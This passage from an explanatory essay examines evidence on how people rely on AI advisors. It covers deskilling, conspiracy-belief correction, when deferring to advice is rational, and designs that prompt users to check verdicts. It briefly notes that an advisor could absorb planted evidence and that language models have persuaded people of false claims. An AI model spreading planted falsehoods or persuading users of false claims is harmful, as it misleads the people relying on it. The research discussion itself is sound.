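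The researchers recruited 105 people, but 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. The remaining 67 were enough to detect a large change, but too few to rule out a moderate one in the tests before AI use.

The study is stronger evidence that the chatbot failed to teach people to spot fakes. After three sessions, they were no better at it by themselves, yet 18 of the 67 participants had gone from doubting the AI to saying it had taught them how. Someone who wrongly believes they have learned this skill may feel less need for other checks.

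The study also can't show overreliance, because the researchers had removed six items that their system misjudged. The chatbot's verdicts on the remaining items were right, so people who changed their minds to agree with it were doing what they should.

Evidence from medicine makes a real loss of skill more plausible. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced an AI aid, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 22% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, down from about 28% before. That study wasn't a randomized experiment either, and the patients may also have changed. But the participants were experts doing their regular work over several months, rather than volunteers in a 40-minute session.

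### Corrections that last

A conversation with AI can have lasting benefits even if it teaches no general skill. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo, since replaced, responded to their reasons over three rounds of conversation. Average belief in the theory fell by about a fifth and was still lower two months later.

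Later work suggests that the facts persuaded people. According to Rani and colleagues, the effect disappeared when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using counterevidence. This is encouraging because it means people responded to reasons they could examine rather than simply deferring to a machine.

The result is compatible with the month-long study, because a person may permanently stop believing one false claim without getting better at judging the next. When someone keeps asking about new shops and websites, the advisor helps only with those it judges correctly.

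Costello, Pennycook and Rand also instructed their model to reduce false beliefs. An advisor that has absorbed planted evidence could present it just as patiently. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments in which language models persuaded people of false claims. It is unknown whether people would still believe a mistaken endorsement of a shop or news site two months later.

### When following the advice makes sense

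Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following good advice is rational, as do Shaw and Nave, whose figures support the point. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, having the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong. At those rates, people gain on average if the assistant is right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time and people used it the same way, they would solve 69% of the puzzles, compared with 46% on their own.

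People could do even better by rejecting only the wrong advice, but they would need a way to recognize it. Telling users to be more skeptical in general might make them reject right and wrong advice alike. If the advisor is accurate, underreliance could then do more harm than overreliance.

Checking also takes time. Suppose that 1% of the shops an advisor approves are fraudulent and that a fraudulent shop costs the buyer $50. A perfect check would save an average of 50 cents, which is not worth ten minutes to most people. With $5,000 at stake, the same check would save an average of $50. It is therefore sensible to accept the advisor's word on small purchases and investigate large ones.

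Shoppers who each sensibly decide not to investigate can leave everyone exposed to fraud. A shopper who finds a fraud can warn others, but gets nothing for doing so. In the earlier example, 20 investigators among 2,000 customers were almost certain to expose a scam. If every customer decides that checking isn't worth 50 cents, there may be no investigators. Fraudsters who steal small sums benefit most, as the repairman in Zhengzhou seems to have done.

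### Designs that leave room for checking

An assistant can ask users for their own view before giving its verdict. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar designs in an experiment where people chose healthier meals with help from a simulated AI. People accepted wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were simply shown the advice with an explanation. They also liked the more demanding designs least, which is a problem for a company that wants users to return.

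When many people use the same AI advisor, recording their own impression of a shop or news story before they see its verdict has another advantage, because their reports then contain independent evidence. In the model by Lu and colleagues, a crowd that sees the AI's label first can produce 1,000 posts that add no evidence beyond the label.

Making the advice optional is probably not enough on its own. In the film experiments, people who could choose whether to see the AI's advice asked for it on about five out of six questions, and they declined to answer almost as rarely as people who saw the advice automatically.

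Warnings about uncertainty also need care. Li and Aral's highlighting lowered trust even when it marked some of the text as highly certain, but they did not test whether it helped people tell which statements were true. In the headline experiment, an unsure verdict sometimes made people more likely to believe a false story. A plain statement of what is missing, such as "I found no independent record of this company," might be more useful than a color or a vague hedge, though none of these experiments tested such a statement.

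Feedback looks more promising, since people rejected wrong advice twice as often when they were both paid and shown the results immediately. An advisor can't reveal at once whether a shop is honest, but it could ask two weeks later whether the order arrived. Answering would remind users that the advisor's verdicts can be wrong, and would give the operator complaints it might otherwise never receive. A fraudster could submit false answers, so the operator would need some proof of purchase.

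Software can do some checks better than people. Participants in Li and Aral's study did not react to a broken link, but a program can detect one before the user sees the answer. Recognizing that a working link leads to a dishonest page is harder, though a second model that hasn't read the planted text could help.

No single design has consistently improved people's ability to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis counted 7 experiments in which an intervention had a positive effect on this ability, 5 with a negative effect and 6 with no explicit effect. Of the 22 experiments in their review, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI, so professionals working with a real assistant might react differently.

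Helping people now may also conflict with helping them later. Rani and colleagues studied which conversational strategies were associated with better detection of fake news. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation and better afterwards on their own. The evidence is weak, because the researchers compared up to 21 strategies at three points, and about three comparisons could look significant by chance. But if the pattern is real, an operator that measures only how well people do with the assistant's help would remove the questions that help them learn to manage without it.
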